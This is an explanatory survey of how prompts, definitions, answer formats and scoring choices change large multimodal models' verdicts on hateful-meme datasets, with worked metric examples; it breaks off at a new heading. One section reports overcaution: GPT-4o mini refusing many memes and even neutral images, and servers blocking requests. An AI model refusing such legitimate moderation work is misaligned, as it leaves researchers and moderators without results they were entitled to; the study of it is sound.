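# How prompting, reasoning, examples and fine-tuning change what large multimodal models judge hateful

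## Hateful memes, multimodal models and how verdicts are scored

Hateful meme detection means deciding whether a meme, an image with a short text laid over it, attacks people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or sex. Social media companies want software to do this because nobody can inspect every post by hand. Researchers first trained small specialised classifiers. They now also use large multimodal models (LMMs), general-purpose models that take images and text and answer in text. Many papers call them vision-language models (VLMs). To test a model, researchers show it a meme, ask whether the meme is hateful, and compare the answer with the label that human annotators chose. The answer can change when researchers reword the question, ask for reasoning first, put labelled examples in the prompt or train the model further. It then takes some care to tell whether the model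 got better at recognising hate or just became more likely to answer "hateful".

A meme can be nasty even when its words and picture are each harmless. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk. "Look how many people love you" similarly becomes an insult over a picture of a tumbleweed. To see the insult in the skunk meme, a reader has to connect "you" with the animal and remember what skunks are known for. When Facebook AI, where Kiela's team worked, released the paper's dataset, it explained that people take in a meme's words and photo together, and that software that analyses them separately will miss their combined meaning. These examples are only mean, but the same mechanism produces hate speech without a single hateful word when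 the target is a religious or ethnic group.

The dataset is best known for its benign confounders, which are harmless memes that annotators made from hateful ones by changing only the image or only the text, and changing as little as possible. The skunk meme becomes harmless if roses replace the skunk and the caption stays the same. It also becomes harmless if the skunk stays and the caption is changed to "skunks have a very particular smell". A classifier that reads only text must give the skunk meme and the roses meme the same verdict, because their captions are identical, so it gets one of them wrong. A classifier that looks only at images likewise gets one of the two skunk memes wrong.

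Kiela and colleagues trained several classifiers on the dataset. Those that used images alone reached 52 to 53% accuracy on a test set where guessing gives 50%. A text-only classifier reached 62.8%, the best image-and-text model 69.5%, and human annotators 84.7%. The confounders therefore almost stopped classifiers from succeeding with the image alone, but only partly stopped them from succeeding with the text alone. One reason is that in a tenth of the test memes, either the text or the image is hateful on its own, and it is almost always the text.

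### How a model turns a meme into a verdict

An LMM joins a language model to an image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of vectors. Many LMMs use the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet to give a picture and its matching caption similar vectors. A connector then converts the image vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The connector can be as small as a single projection layer, as in MiniGPT-4, an early open model that keeps the weights of its encoder and language model fixed. The language model processes the image vectors and the words of the prompt as one long sequence. The prompt often includes a transcript of the meme's caption as well as the question, so the model doesn't have to rely on reading the text in the picture.

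The verdict comes out at the end of that sequence. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, describe the usual set-up, in which the model has to produce one word, "benign" or "hateful". The last hidden state, a vector that summarises everything so far, passes through a final linear layer. That layer assigns a number z to every word in the vocabulary (strictly, to every token, which may be a piece of a word). A softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

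p(word) = exp(z of that word) / sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary

Only the answer words matter for the verdict, so a convenient score for a meme is

s = p("hateful") / (p("hateful") + p("benign"))

Suppose the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.30 and "benign" 0.45, with the remaining 0.25 spread over words that don't answer the question. Then s is 0.40. If the model answers with the likelier of the two words, it will answer "benign", which is equivalent to using a decision threshold of 0.5 on s. The threshold doesn't have to be 0.5. A moderator who worries more about missed hate than about false alarms could set it at 0.35, and the same meme would then count as hateful.

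### Six datasets and four kinds of harm

The label that a model has to match depends on who built the dataset. Hateful Memes, the Facebook dataset, has a narrow definition. Kiela and colleagues define hate as a direct or indirect attack on people for their religion, caste, race, ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, disability, disease, sex, gender identity or sexual orientation. "Attack" means violent or dehumanising speech (comparing people with animals, say), a statement that they are inferior, or a call to exclude or segregate them. Mocking a hate crime also counts. A mild example would be a photo of a closed gate under a line telling people of one nationality to stay out. The definition excludes attacks on terrorist organisations, and it excludes insults to famous politicians unless the insult is based on one of the listed characteristics. Because of these exceptions, a model needs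 to know who the people in the picture are.

To build this dataset, the team started from more than a million images in public social media groups in the United States and removed duplicates, non-memes and anything with slurs. Annotators then rebuilt the remaining memes on licensed stock photos that kept the original meaning, which produced 10,000 memes. A competition in 2020 added a harder "unseen" test set of 2,000. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) lists 674 memes in that test set as adversarial confounders, harmless memes that the organisers picked because VisualBERT, an image-and-text model of the time, had got them wrong.

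Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, collected the memes for MAMI (Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification) from Twitter, Reddit and meme-sharing sites, partly by searching threads by people who call themselves anti-feminist. Under the guidelines, a meme is misogynous if it depicts an offensive, sexist or hateful scene that targets a woman or women, even if the misogyny is weak or implicit. It can take the form of shaming, stereotype, objectification or violence. In one training meme, the speaker demands a sandwich and warns the "woman" not to make them ask twice. Annotators marked it as misogynous, but it is much less clear whether it would count as hate speech under Facebook's definition, since a stereotype about kitchens need not dehumanise women or call for their exclusion.

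MultiOFF labels memes for offensiveness, which depends more on the insult than on the group it targets. In *Multimodal Meme Dataset (MultiOFF) for Identifying Offensive Content in Image and Text*, Suryawanshi, Chakravarthi and colleagues (2020) used memes about the 2016 US presidential election and defined a meme as offensive if it is an attempt to damage the social identity of a person or community or to lower their prestige. Their example is a meme that shames Hillary Clinton's supporters. Political allegiance is not among Facebook's protected characteristics, so the meme can be offensive without being hateful. The guidelines also told annotators to label a meme offensive when they could not decide whether it was sarcastic.

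"Harmful" is the widest term. In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) collected COVID-19 memes from Google Image Search and public Instagram groups to build HarMeme, which later papers also call Harm-C. They called a meme harmful if it could hurt an individual, an organisation, a community or society at large, including through mental abuse, defamation or damage to property. In their view, every hateful or offensive meme is harmful, but many harmful memes are neither. One example likens American news channels such as CNN to China, implying that the channels censor. Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021) introduced a companion dataset on US politics, Harm-P, in *MOMENTA*. It includes a meme that does some damage to Joe Biden during an election but is arguably not hateful or offensive. Annotators graded the memes in both datasets as very harmful,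 partially harmful or harmless, and researchers usually merge the two harmful grades.

PrideMM, the newest of the six, returns to the word "hate" but uses it more loosely. For *MemeCLIP*, Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024) collected memes, posters and infographics about the LGBTQ+ movement posted on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit between 2020 and 2024. Annotators had to separate images that intentionally convey hateful sentiment from those that express strong disagreement without offensive language. A poster that politely objects to a Pride event should therefore not count as hateful. But the target can be an organisation, such as the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A, an abstract topic or an unspecified "you". Those targets account for about 43% of the images labelled "hate". Facebook's definition, which requires an attack on people for what they are, would not obviously cover them.

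| Dataset | Memes | Subject | What a "yes" means | Yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 10,000, plus the unseen test set | Protected groups | Attack based on a protected characteristic | 500 / 500 (test) |
| MAMI | 11,000 | Women | Offensive, sexist or hateful scene about women | 500 / 500 (test) |
| HarMeme (Harm-C) | 3,544 | COVID-19 | Potential harm to anyone, including organisations | 124 / 230 (test) |
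| Harm-P | 3,552 | US politics | Same as HarMeme | 173 / 182 (test) |
| MultiOFF | 743 | 2016 US election | Intent to damage someone's identity or prestige | 59 / 90 (test) |
| PrideMM | 5,063 | LGBTQ+ movement | Intentionally hateful sentiment | 2,482 / 2,581 (whole set) |

Each meme in MultiOFF's small test set counts for two thirds of a percentage point, so a gain of two points means that the model classified a net three more memes correctly.

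### Accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC

Here, "hateful" is the positive class. A true positive (TP) is a hateful meme that the model calls hateful, and a false negative (FN) is a hateful meme that it calls harmless. A false positive (FP) is a harmless meme that it calls hateful, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless meme that it calls harmless. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, (TP + TN) divided by the number of memes.

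F1 looks at one class at a time. Precision is the share of the model's "hateful" verdicts that are right, recall is the share of hateful memes that it finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 (hateful) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Replacing TP with TN in the formula gives the F1 of the harmless class. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, with each class weighted equally regardless of its size. Fersini and colleagues used macro-F1 to rank the entries in the MAMI competition.

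Why bother with a second measure? Consider the unseen Hateful Memes test set as Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *GOAT-Bench*, count it, with 750 hateful and 1,250 non-hateful memes. (Lippe and colleagues list 729 hateful ones, which would shift the figures below by about a point at most.) Suppose a program ignores its input and always answers "not hateful":

- It gets all 1,250 harmless memes right, so its accuracy is 1,250 / 2,000, or 62.5%.
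- For the harmless class, TN is 1,250, the 750 missed memes are false negatives and there are no false positives. F1 is 2,500 / 3,250, or 76.9.
- For the hateful class TP is zero, so F1 is zero.
- Macro-F1 is the average of 76.9 and 0, about 38.5.

A program that gives every meme the same label can reach 62.5% accuracy without having learned anything, and macro-F1 makes this clearer. On a balanced set, such a program gets 50% accuracy, but its F1 is 66.7 on one class and 0 on the other, so its macro-F1 is 33.3. In general, if a share q of the memes belongs to the class it always predicts, its accuracy is q and its macro-F1 is q / (1 + q). That gives 60.4% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 37.7 on MultiOFF's test set, and 51.3% and 33.9 on Harm-P. Pramanick and colleagues reported this baseline for HarMeme, with 64.76% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 39.30.

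Real models do score at these floors. Lin and colleagues measured 50.00% accuracy and 33.34 macro-F1 for CogVLM, an open LMM, on a balanced set of sarcastic and non-sarcastic posts. A model that gave every post the same answer would get almost exactly those scores.

A paper that reports "F1" without "macro" may also mean the F1 of the positive class alone. For GPT-4o on Harm-P, Mei and colleagues report 52.4% accuracy and an F1 of 5.6. Macro-F1 cannot fall below about 34 at that accuracy, so the 5.6 must be the F1 of the harmful class. It means that GPT-4o flagged hardly any harmful memes, and it is not comparable with a macro-F1 from another paper.

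AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC in many tables), is calculated from the scores behind the verdicts. The curve plots the share of hateful memes the model would flag against the share of harmless ones it would flag, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen hateful meme has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, which papers usually print as 100, and a constant answer gives 50, however unbalanced the set. Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main measure for Hateful Memes, with accuracy beside it because readers find accuracy easier to interpret. The curve can also show whether one model's lead over another depends on the choice of threshold. *DARC-CLIP* (2026) presents curves for hate detection on PrideMM in which a new CLIP-based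 classifier beats Shah and colleagues' MemeCLIP across thresholds.

### Better ranking or a moved threshold

A new prompt or other intervention can help in two ways. It can improve the ranking, so that hateful memes score above harmless ones more often. It can also shift all the scores up or down without changing their order, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. AUROC depends only on the ranking, but accuracy and macro-F1 also depend on where the scores fall relative to the threshold, so they can rise even when the ranking gets worse.

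This example uses invented scores for four hateful and four harmless memes. AUROC compares the score of each hateful meme with that of each harmless one, 16 pairs in all.

| | Scores of hateful memes | Scores of harmless memes | Threshold | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0.48, 0.44, 0.40, 0.12 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 33.3 | 81.3 |
| New prompt | 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50 | 75.0% | 75.0 | 68.8 |
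| Old prompt, lower threshold | 0.48, 0.44, 0.40, 0.12 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.35 | 87.5% | 87.3 | 81.3 |

With the old prompt, every score is below 0.5, so the model answers "not hateful" all eight times and its accuracy is at the constant-answer floor. Yet its scores rank 13 of the 16 pairs correctly. The new prompt raises the scores and increases accuracy by 25 points, which would look like a success in a paper that reported only accuracy, but the new scores rank only 11 pairs correctly. The last row keeps the old prompt and lowers the threshold to 0.35, which gives clearly higher accuracy than the new prompt. No threshold would raise the new prompt's accuracy above 75%.

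The same pattern appears in published results. Mei and colleagues tested Qwen2VL-2B, a small open LMM, on Hateful Memes, first with no labelled examples and then with four in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 59.1%, while AUROC fell from 64.8 to 61.7. The examples seem to have changed how readily the model answered "hateful", and they slightly worsened its ranking of the memes.

A badly placed threshold can also hide a decent ranking. In the same experiments, LLaVA-1.5-7B, another open model, had an AUROC of 71.4 on HarMeme without examples, well above chance. But with the cut-off at 0.5, its accuracy was 48.6%, far below the roughly 65% it would have scored by calling every meme harmless. That gap is about 58 of the 354 memes, which means the model wrongly flagged about 58 more harmless memes than it correctly flagged harmful ones.

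Moving the threshold can still be a real improvement for someone who has to act on the verdicts, but it takes little effort, since anybody with the scores and a few hundred labelled memes can choose a better threshold without changing the prompt or the model. This is not possible with some commercial models. Mei and colleagues could not obtain word probabilities from GPT-4o, so they report no AUROC for it. When a new prompt raises the accuracy of a model like that, the verdicts alone seldom show whether it now ranks memes better or only flags them more readily.

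## Asking a model directly whether a meme is hateful

The simplest test, called zero-shot testing, gives the model only a meme and the question, without labelled examples, a request to reason or extra training. It provides the baseline for judging every other method. GOAT-Bench, which Lin and colleagues assembled from existing datasets, applies this test to 6,626 memes in five yes/no tasks. The hatefulness task uses the 2,000 memes of the unseen Hateful Memes test set, misogyny uses 1,000 from MAMI, offensiveness uses all 743 from MultiOFF, and harmfulness uses 1,063 from Harm-C and Harm-P. The fifth task uses 1,820 image–text pairs from Twitter to test for sarcasm, which isn't abuse but which people often use to disguise an insult.

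A professional linguist rechecked the labels, and Lin and colleagues kept only memes whose old and new labels agreed. For the first three tasks, the number of memes equals the number in the full source set, so the check seems to have removed none from those tasks.

### How GOAT-Bench asks and scores

The prompt contains the meme's image and a transcript of its text, and ends with the question "is this meme hateful?" For the other tasks, only the adjective changes. The prompt doesn't define the adjective, so the answer depends on how the model interprets "offensive" or "harmful". Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose the most likely next word instead of sampling, and they averaged three runs. They also adjusted the prompt slightly for models that didn't answer in a usable form.

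Lin and colleagues used hand-written text-search patterns (regular expressions) to turn each model's free-text answers into a yes or a no. They took answers that stayed ambiguous as a sign that the model couldn't make the judgment, and the scores suggest that they counted them as errors. MMGPT, an early open model, got only 29.1% of the MultiOFF memes right, although calling every meme offensive would have given 41%. Its accuracy and macro-F1 together fit one breakdown almost exactly, with 216 of the 305 offensive memes right and none of the 438 harmless ones. If the model had really judged the other 89 offensive memes "not offensive", it should have given the same answer to at least a few harmless memes, and those would have counted as correct. A very low score on GOAT-Bench can therefore mean that a model failed to answer the question.

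Later studies leave less room for this. The prompt in *SyRHM* (2026) includes Facebook's definition of hate and requires a machine-readable reply with a single true-or-false field.

### GPT-4V, GPT-4o and the open models

Lin and colleagues first tested eleven models, all from before March 2024, and later added five newer ones. The table gives macro-F1 for some of these models. The last row is the score a model would get by giving the majority answer to every meme.

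| Model | Hateful | Misogynistic | Offensive | Sarcastic | Harmful | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 71.3 | 80.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 | 63.0 | 70.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 61.4 | 48.7 | 58.4 | 72.9 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 | 71.4 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| MMGPT | 27.3 | 33.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 24.8 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o (added later) | 69.0 | 81.1 | 61.2 | 78.4 | 64.1 | 70.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (added later) | 67.8 | 80.2 | 55.9 | 66.6 | 53.7 | 64.9 |
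| Qwen2-VL, 7B (added later) | 68.6 | 75.2 | 54.9 | 70.2 | 48.3 | 63.4 |
| Majority answer every time | 38.5 | 33.3 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 36.8 | 35.8 |

In the first round, GPT-4V led with 70.3 overall, and no open model reached 62. The overall score is a plain average of the five tasks, so it can hide large differences on individual tasks. LLaVA-1.5 beat GPT-4V on harmfulness but was 32 points behind it on misogyny. In the second round, Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored almost as high as GPT-4o on hatefulness.

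GPT-4V and GPT-4o both judge hatefulness with 71.7% accuracy (1,434 of 2,000 memes), but their macro-F1 scores differ. For each model, only one split of the correct verdicts between hateful and harmless memes produces its macro-F1. GPT-4V must have caught about 595 of the 750 hateful memes and wrongly flagged about 410 harmless ones, while GPT-4o must have caught about 420 and wrongly flagged about 235. The newer model missed about twice as many hateful memes and raised far fewer false alarms, which looks more like a higher threshold for calling a meme hateful than a change in ability.

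Direct prompting can fail outside English. GPT-4V scored 68.1 macro-F1 on Chinese memes, but on a set that mixes Hindi and English it had 51.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 33.8, which is what a model would score by giving every meme the same answer. Qwen2-VL's scores on the Hindi-English set fit the same pattern.

### Results from 2026

Zero-shot scores on Hateful Memes have hardly changed since GPT-4V. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 71.7 for GPT-5.5. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.6 for GPT-5-mini, 70.0 for GPT-4.1-mini and 68.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. These studies didn't all use the same test memes or prompt, so differences of a few points mean little.

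HarMeme shows much larger gaps between models. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) examined whether specialised meme classifiers were still worth building. In April 2026 they took the strongest model from each of four families on the leaderboard of MMMU-Pro, a general test of reasoning about images, and ran all four on the 354 HarMeme test memes. The prompt described harmful content in one sentence and asked for only a 1 or a 0. The four models appear to be the newest with published zero-shot results on any of the six datasets. There seem to be no comparable results yet for models released since mid-2026.

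| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Harmful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 77.8 | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 60.7 | 31% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 58.4 | 25% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 52.0 | about 20% | about 15% |

Calling every meme harmless would give 65.0%, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini beat that by only 16 and 12 memes, and Kimi was below it.

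Sharma and Patil report the accuracy and AUROC. The last two columns follow from them. If a model returns only 0 or 1, its AUROC is the average of two shares: the harmful memes it flags and the harmless memes it leaves alone. HarMeme's test set has 124 harmful memes and 230 harmless ones, and GPT-5.5 got 246 right. If x is the number of harmful memes it caught, then

x / 124 + (246 − x) / 230 = 2 × 0.6073

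which gives x = 39. The same sum gives 92 for Claude and 31 for Gemini. All three come out as whole numbers, a good sign that Sharma and Patil did calculate AUROC from the bare verdicts.

Sharma and Patil conclude from the AUROC scores that several models struggle to separate harmful memes from harmless ones. But an AUROC calculated from yes/no verdicts, unlike the usual AUROC calculated from scores, depends on the model's threshold for answering "harmful". GPT-5.5 and Gemini very rarely gave that answer, and GPT-4o gave it just as rarely on Harm-P. These models may rank the memes badly, or they may rank them well but apply a higher threshold for harm than HarMeme's annotators did.

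The small trained classifiers did much better. Sharma and Patil's own MemePIVOT, built on a frozen CLIP encoder, reached 88.0% accuracy on the same test set, and Shah and colleagues' MemeCLIP reached 84.8%. Even BERT, an older language model that saw only the captions, reached 75.8% after training, beating three of the four large models. The comparison is useful for choosing a moderation system, but it isn't a fair test of understanding. The classifiers had learned how HarMeme's annotators label memes by training on about 3,000 of them, while the large models had only one sentence to guide them. That sentence was also rather unclear, since it included "content potentially related to COVID-19" in the definition.

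Cost favours the small classifiers too. For 354 memes, Claude used about 96,000 tokens and Gemini about 490,000, or nearly 1,400 per meme.

### Mistakes that recur

Models often miss hate that depends on a fact outside the meme. In one of Lin and colleagues' case studies, the caption "this gas bill is getting expensive" appears over a photo of Hitler at a desk. GPT-4V called the meme non-hateful and explained it as a joke about household expenses. It described the man only as absorbed in his papers, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4V failed to recognise him or recognised him and missed the reference to the gas chambers.

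*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found similar misses in a balanced sample of 500 Hateful Memes items. Qwen2-7B and Claude 3 Haiku both failed to flag a meme that paired a picture of a distressed immigrant family at the border with a caption about a family trip in Mexico. Qwen2-7B described the border agent and the migrants correctly but still judged the meme harmless. These are small, older models with poor recall. GPT-4o mini found 51% of the hateful memes and Qwen2-7B found 34%.

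The opposite mistake is to flag a meme because it names a group. In the same study, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku flagged a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish". LLaVA-7B's justification was that the text insulted someone's religion, which it didn't.

Bhaskar and colleagues built a dataset that makes this mistake easy to measure. They made ten versions of each of 500 base memes, changing only the target group, for a total of 5,000 memes. A third look hateful at first sight but are harmless, such as posts that argue against hate. On the 4,500 test memes, GPT-5-mini had 58.4% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 50.2, although answering "hateful" every time would give 66.7% accuracy. Its accuracy and macro-F1 imply that it flagged about 74% of the hateful memes and 73% of the harmless ones. Its verdicts therefore barely separate hateful memes from harmless ones in this dataset, even though the same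 model did better than most on Hateful Memes.

Part of the reason is that the harmless memes are deliberately difficult. Bhaskar and colleagues grouped the errors and found that memes in distorted lettering were the largest group of false alarms for every model they examined. They think the models could still read the group's name but missed the friendly words around it. Posts against hate were another common false alarm. The models also missed hate that avoided the usual vocabulary, for example by writing skin colours as the web colour codes for black and white, or by announcing an "opposite day" and then praising the group.

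GPT-5-mini flags too many memes here, while GPT-5.5 flags too few on HarMeme. The models and prompts differ, but the contrast fits the idea that naming a group makes a model more likely to answer "hateful", while models often miss harm to a politician or an institution. If so, no single threshold would suit both datasets.

A model can also misread a meme and still judge it correctly. GPT-4o mini rightly flagged a racist meme about Black children in Chowdhury and colleagues' sample, but its justification objected to the meme's standard opening phrase and ignored the line about a shooting range, which made it hateful. LLaVA-7B rightly flagged a misogynistic meme but quoted a sentence that wasn't in it. Both verdicts count as correct when accuracy is measured. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict, especially in Lin and colleagues' case studies, where GPT-4V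 had to explain a prediction it had already made. But they do show that the model couldn't give a moderator a usable reason.

### Refusals and blocked requests

Sometimes a meme gets no verdict because the model refuses the request or the company's server blocks the meme before the model answers. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) left OpenAI's o-series reasoning models out of their comparison because the server blocked more than 30% of requests.

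Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, studied refusals directly. They gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training set. Of the 487 usable records, 144 were refusals. They then sent the image from each refused meme on its own, with a neutral request to analyse it. The model refused 72 of these images, including a neutral photo of a Pride parade and a popular picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. For the other 72, Selvanayagam and Kurti concluded that the text must have caused the original refusal, and that separate filters for text and images act before the model can combine the two. The test doesn't establish this, because the combination of text and image could also have caused the refusal, and they never sent the text alone. The request had also changed from judging hate to describing a picture.

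Selvanayagam and Kurti scored every refusal as a "hateful" verdict, assuming that a safety filter reacts to hate. They label one table of results as excluding refusals, but the table seems to include them, because its four cells (113 true positives, 104 false positives, 258 true negatives and 12 false negatives) add up to 487.

How much this choice matters depends on how many of the 144 refused memes were really hateful, which Selvanayagam and Kurti don't report. The next table assumes 75 were hateful and 69 harmless, roughly the proportion among all the memes counted as flagged. GPT-4o mini's replies are the same in every row.

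| Treatment of the 144 refusals | Memes scored | Accuracy | Recall on hateful memes | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as "hateful" | 487 | 76.2% | 90.4% | 73.9 |
| Leave out | 343 | 86.3% | 76.0% | 76.7 |
| Count as "not hateful" | 487 | 74.9% | 30.4% | 61.3 |
| Count as wrong | 487 | 60.8% | 30.4% | 50.7 |

Macro-F1 varies by 26 points depending on how refusals are counted, which is more than the gap between GPT-4V and most of the open models on GOAT-Bench. Leaving refusals out gives the highest score here because it removes many memes that would otherwise lower it. Counting them as "hateful" makes sense for a platform that sends every refused meme to a human moderator, but the 90% recall then measures the whole system, including the filter, and is weak evidence of whether the model understood the memes.

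If a server blocks a share b of the memes and the model gets a share a of the rest right, its accuracy on the full set lies between (1 − b)a and (1 − b)a + b, whatever the labels of the blocked memes. With 30% blocked and 75% accuracy on the rest, the range is 52.5% to 82.5%. A few missing answers can also go unnoticed. Kimi's 61.76% on HarMeme doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 354 memes, but it does match 210 out of 340, so about 14 memes may have been left out of its score.

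## How the wording of the prompt changes the verdict

The question "is this meme hateful?" leaves the model to decide what counts as hateful and how to answer. A longer prompt can define hate, supply the meme's text, specify the form of the answer, switch to another language or ask the model to judge as a particular kind of person. Some of these changes might improve how the model ranks memes by hatefulness, while others may only move its threshold for calling a meme hateful. Most studies report scores that don't clearly separate these two effects, but their figures often give some evidence of which occurred.

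### A definition and the meme's text

Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues (2024), in *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection*, tested eight prompts on five small open models. The plain prompt told the model to choose between two labels. Three others added a definition of each label from the dataset's own paper, a transcript of the meme's text, or both. Each of these four prompts had two versions, one asking for the label alone and one asking for an explanation of up to 30 words after it. The researchers ran them on 500 validation memes from Hateful Memes and on the test sets of MAMI, Harm-C and Harm-P.

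The table gives macro-F1 for three of the models when they had to give only a label. Each score is an average over the four datasets, weighted by their size.

| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | IDEFICS (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.5 | 35.3 | 43.5 |
| With definition | 57.9 | 45.8 | – |
| With transcript | 53.7 | 41.0 | 52.3 |
| With both | 62.0 | 56.8 | 40.4 |

The dash means that IDEFICS gave a usable label for fewer than 90% of the memes in at least one dataset. The other two models, both versions of InstructBLIP, had this problem with many of the prompts.

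Both LLaVA models did best with the definition and the transcript together, but IDEFICS did best with the transcript alone and lost 12 points when the definition was added. The best prompt also varied by dataset. The larger LLaVA with both additions had the top score on MAMI (67.6), while IDEFICS with only the transcript had the top scores on Harm-C (61.6) and Harm-P (63.1). On Hateful Memes, no model scored above 61 with any prompt.

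It is hard to tell from these scores whether the models got better at separating the memes. Rizwan and colleagues report an AUC, but on the balanced datasets it equals the accuracy, so they seem to have calculated it from the yes/no verdicts. On Harm-C the two classes differ in size, and there accuracy and AUC together reveal how many memes of each kind the model flagged. These are the results for the smaller LLaVA when it had to add an explanation:

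| Prompt | Accuracy | Harmful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.0% | 0 of 124 | 0 of 230 |
| With transcript | 65.0% | 0 of 124 | 0 of 230 |
| With definition | 48.0% | 106 of 124 (85%) | 166 of 230 (72%) |
| With both | 60.5% | 74 of 124 (60%) | 90 of 230 (39%) |

The definition turned a model that flagged nothing into one that flagged most of what it saw. This is mainly a change of threshold, and it isn't surprising, because HarMeme defines harm so broadly. Adding the transcript to the definition then removed 76 false alarms, but also 32 correct flags. The gap between the share of harmful memes flagged and the share of harmless memes flagged widened from 13 to 21 points, which suggests that the transcript helped the model separate the two, although this gap also depends on the threshold. It is impossible to tell whether the definition improved the model's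 ranking of the memes, because without it the model gave every meme the same answer. Accuracy was higher with the two prompts that led the model to catch no harmful memes.

Van and Wu (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, wrote a longer "definition-guided" prompt for Hateful Memes. Its definition is close to Facebook's, and a meme counts as hateful if its image or text is hateful alone, or if the two become hateful together. The model must write a short explanation, then a label, then a probability that the meme is hateful, which makes it possible to calculate an AUROC even for GPT-4o. On the 2,000 unseen test memes, GPT-4o reached 76.85% accuracy and an AUROC of 76.3, compared with 70.7% and 69.1 for Google's Gemini Pro Vision and 62.2% and 63.9 for a LLaVA model.

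Van and Wu credit their prompt for these results, but they compare it with simple prompts only on older models, Flamingo and OpenFlamingo, and do not report testing GPT-4o with a plain question. The closest comparison is GOAT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored 71.7% on the same memes when given a plain question and a transcript. With Van and Wu's prompt and a transcript, it scored 72.85%, or 23 more memes judged correctly. This small gain may come from the request for an explanation or from a different version of GPT-4o.

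GPT-4o did better without the transcript, giving 80 more correct verdicts on the unseen test set. Its AUROC was nearly the same, at 76.3 without the transcript and 75.6 with it, so the transcript seems to have shifted GPT-4o's threshold but barely changed how it ranked the memes. On the earlier test set of 1,000 memes, the transcript raised Gemini's accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% but lowered its AUROC from 70.0 to 66.9.

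Rewording the prompt helps little when a model fails to perceive the hateful content at all. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on images with such content, using increasingly explicit prompts, and no model detected more than about 10% of the images.

### The form of the answer

Asking for an explanation can change the verdict even when the explanation comes second. The example answers in Rizwan and colleagues' prompts put the label first, so a model that followed them couldn't use its explanation to choose the label. Yet when the prompt also included a definition and transcript, asking for an explanation lowered the larger LLaVA's average from 62.0 to 49.6 and raised the smaller one's from 56.8 to 60.5. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.8 or 1.0. Guidelines for reasoning written before the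 verdict work differently, since the model can draw on that reasoning. The order in which a prompt lists the possible answers might also matter, and Multi3Hate, a benchmark of translated memes, varies it.

Some models didn't follow the required format. InstructBLIP labelled one COVID-19 meme "not harmful, but it is not harmless", and IDEFICS once gave both labels for the same meme, with a justification for each.

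Asking for a score instead of a yes/no answer can also change the verdicts. *Hateful Meme Detection through Context-Sensitive Prompting and Fine-Grained Labeling* (Ouyang, Jaidka and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats on InternVL2-8B, an open LMM. The paper's precision and recall figures fit a test set of 490 hateful and 510 harmless memes. On that basis, the model flagged 198 of the hateful memes and 93 of the harmless ones when it answered a plain question with yes or no. When it gave a score, which was then converted into a verdict, it flagged 320 hateful memes and 209 harmless ones, increases of 122 and 116.

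F1 for the hateful class rose from 50.7 to 62.8, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, so the F1 gain comes almost entirely from a shift in the threshold for calling something hateful. The reported AUROC rose only from 61.1 to 62.2. Ouyang and colleagues calculated it from the verdicts alone, although they could have calculated a proper AUROC from the scores.

Asking for a rating on a scale instead of a yes/no answer doesn't always make a model flag much more. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a prompt that defined categories of hateful content. With that prompt, the yes/no format produced 347 flags and the scale produced 357.

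### Better prompts or better training data

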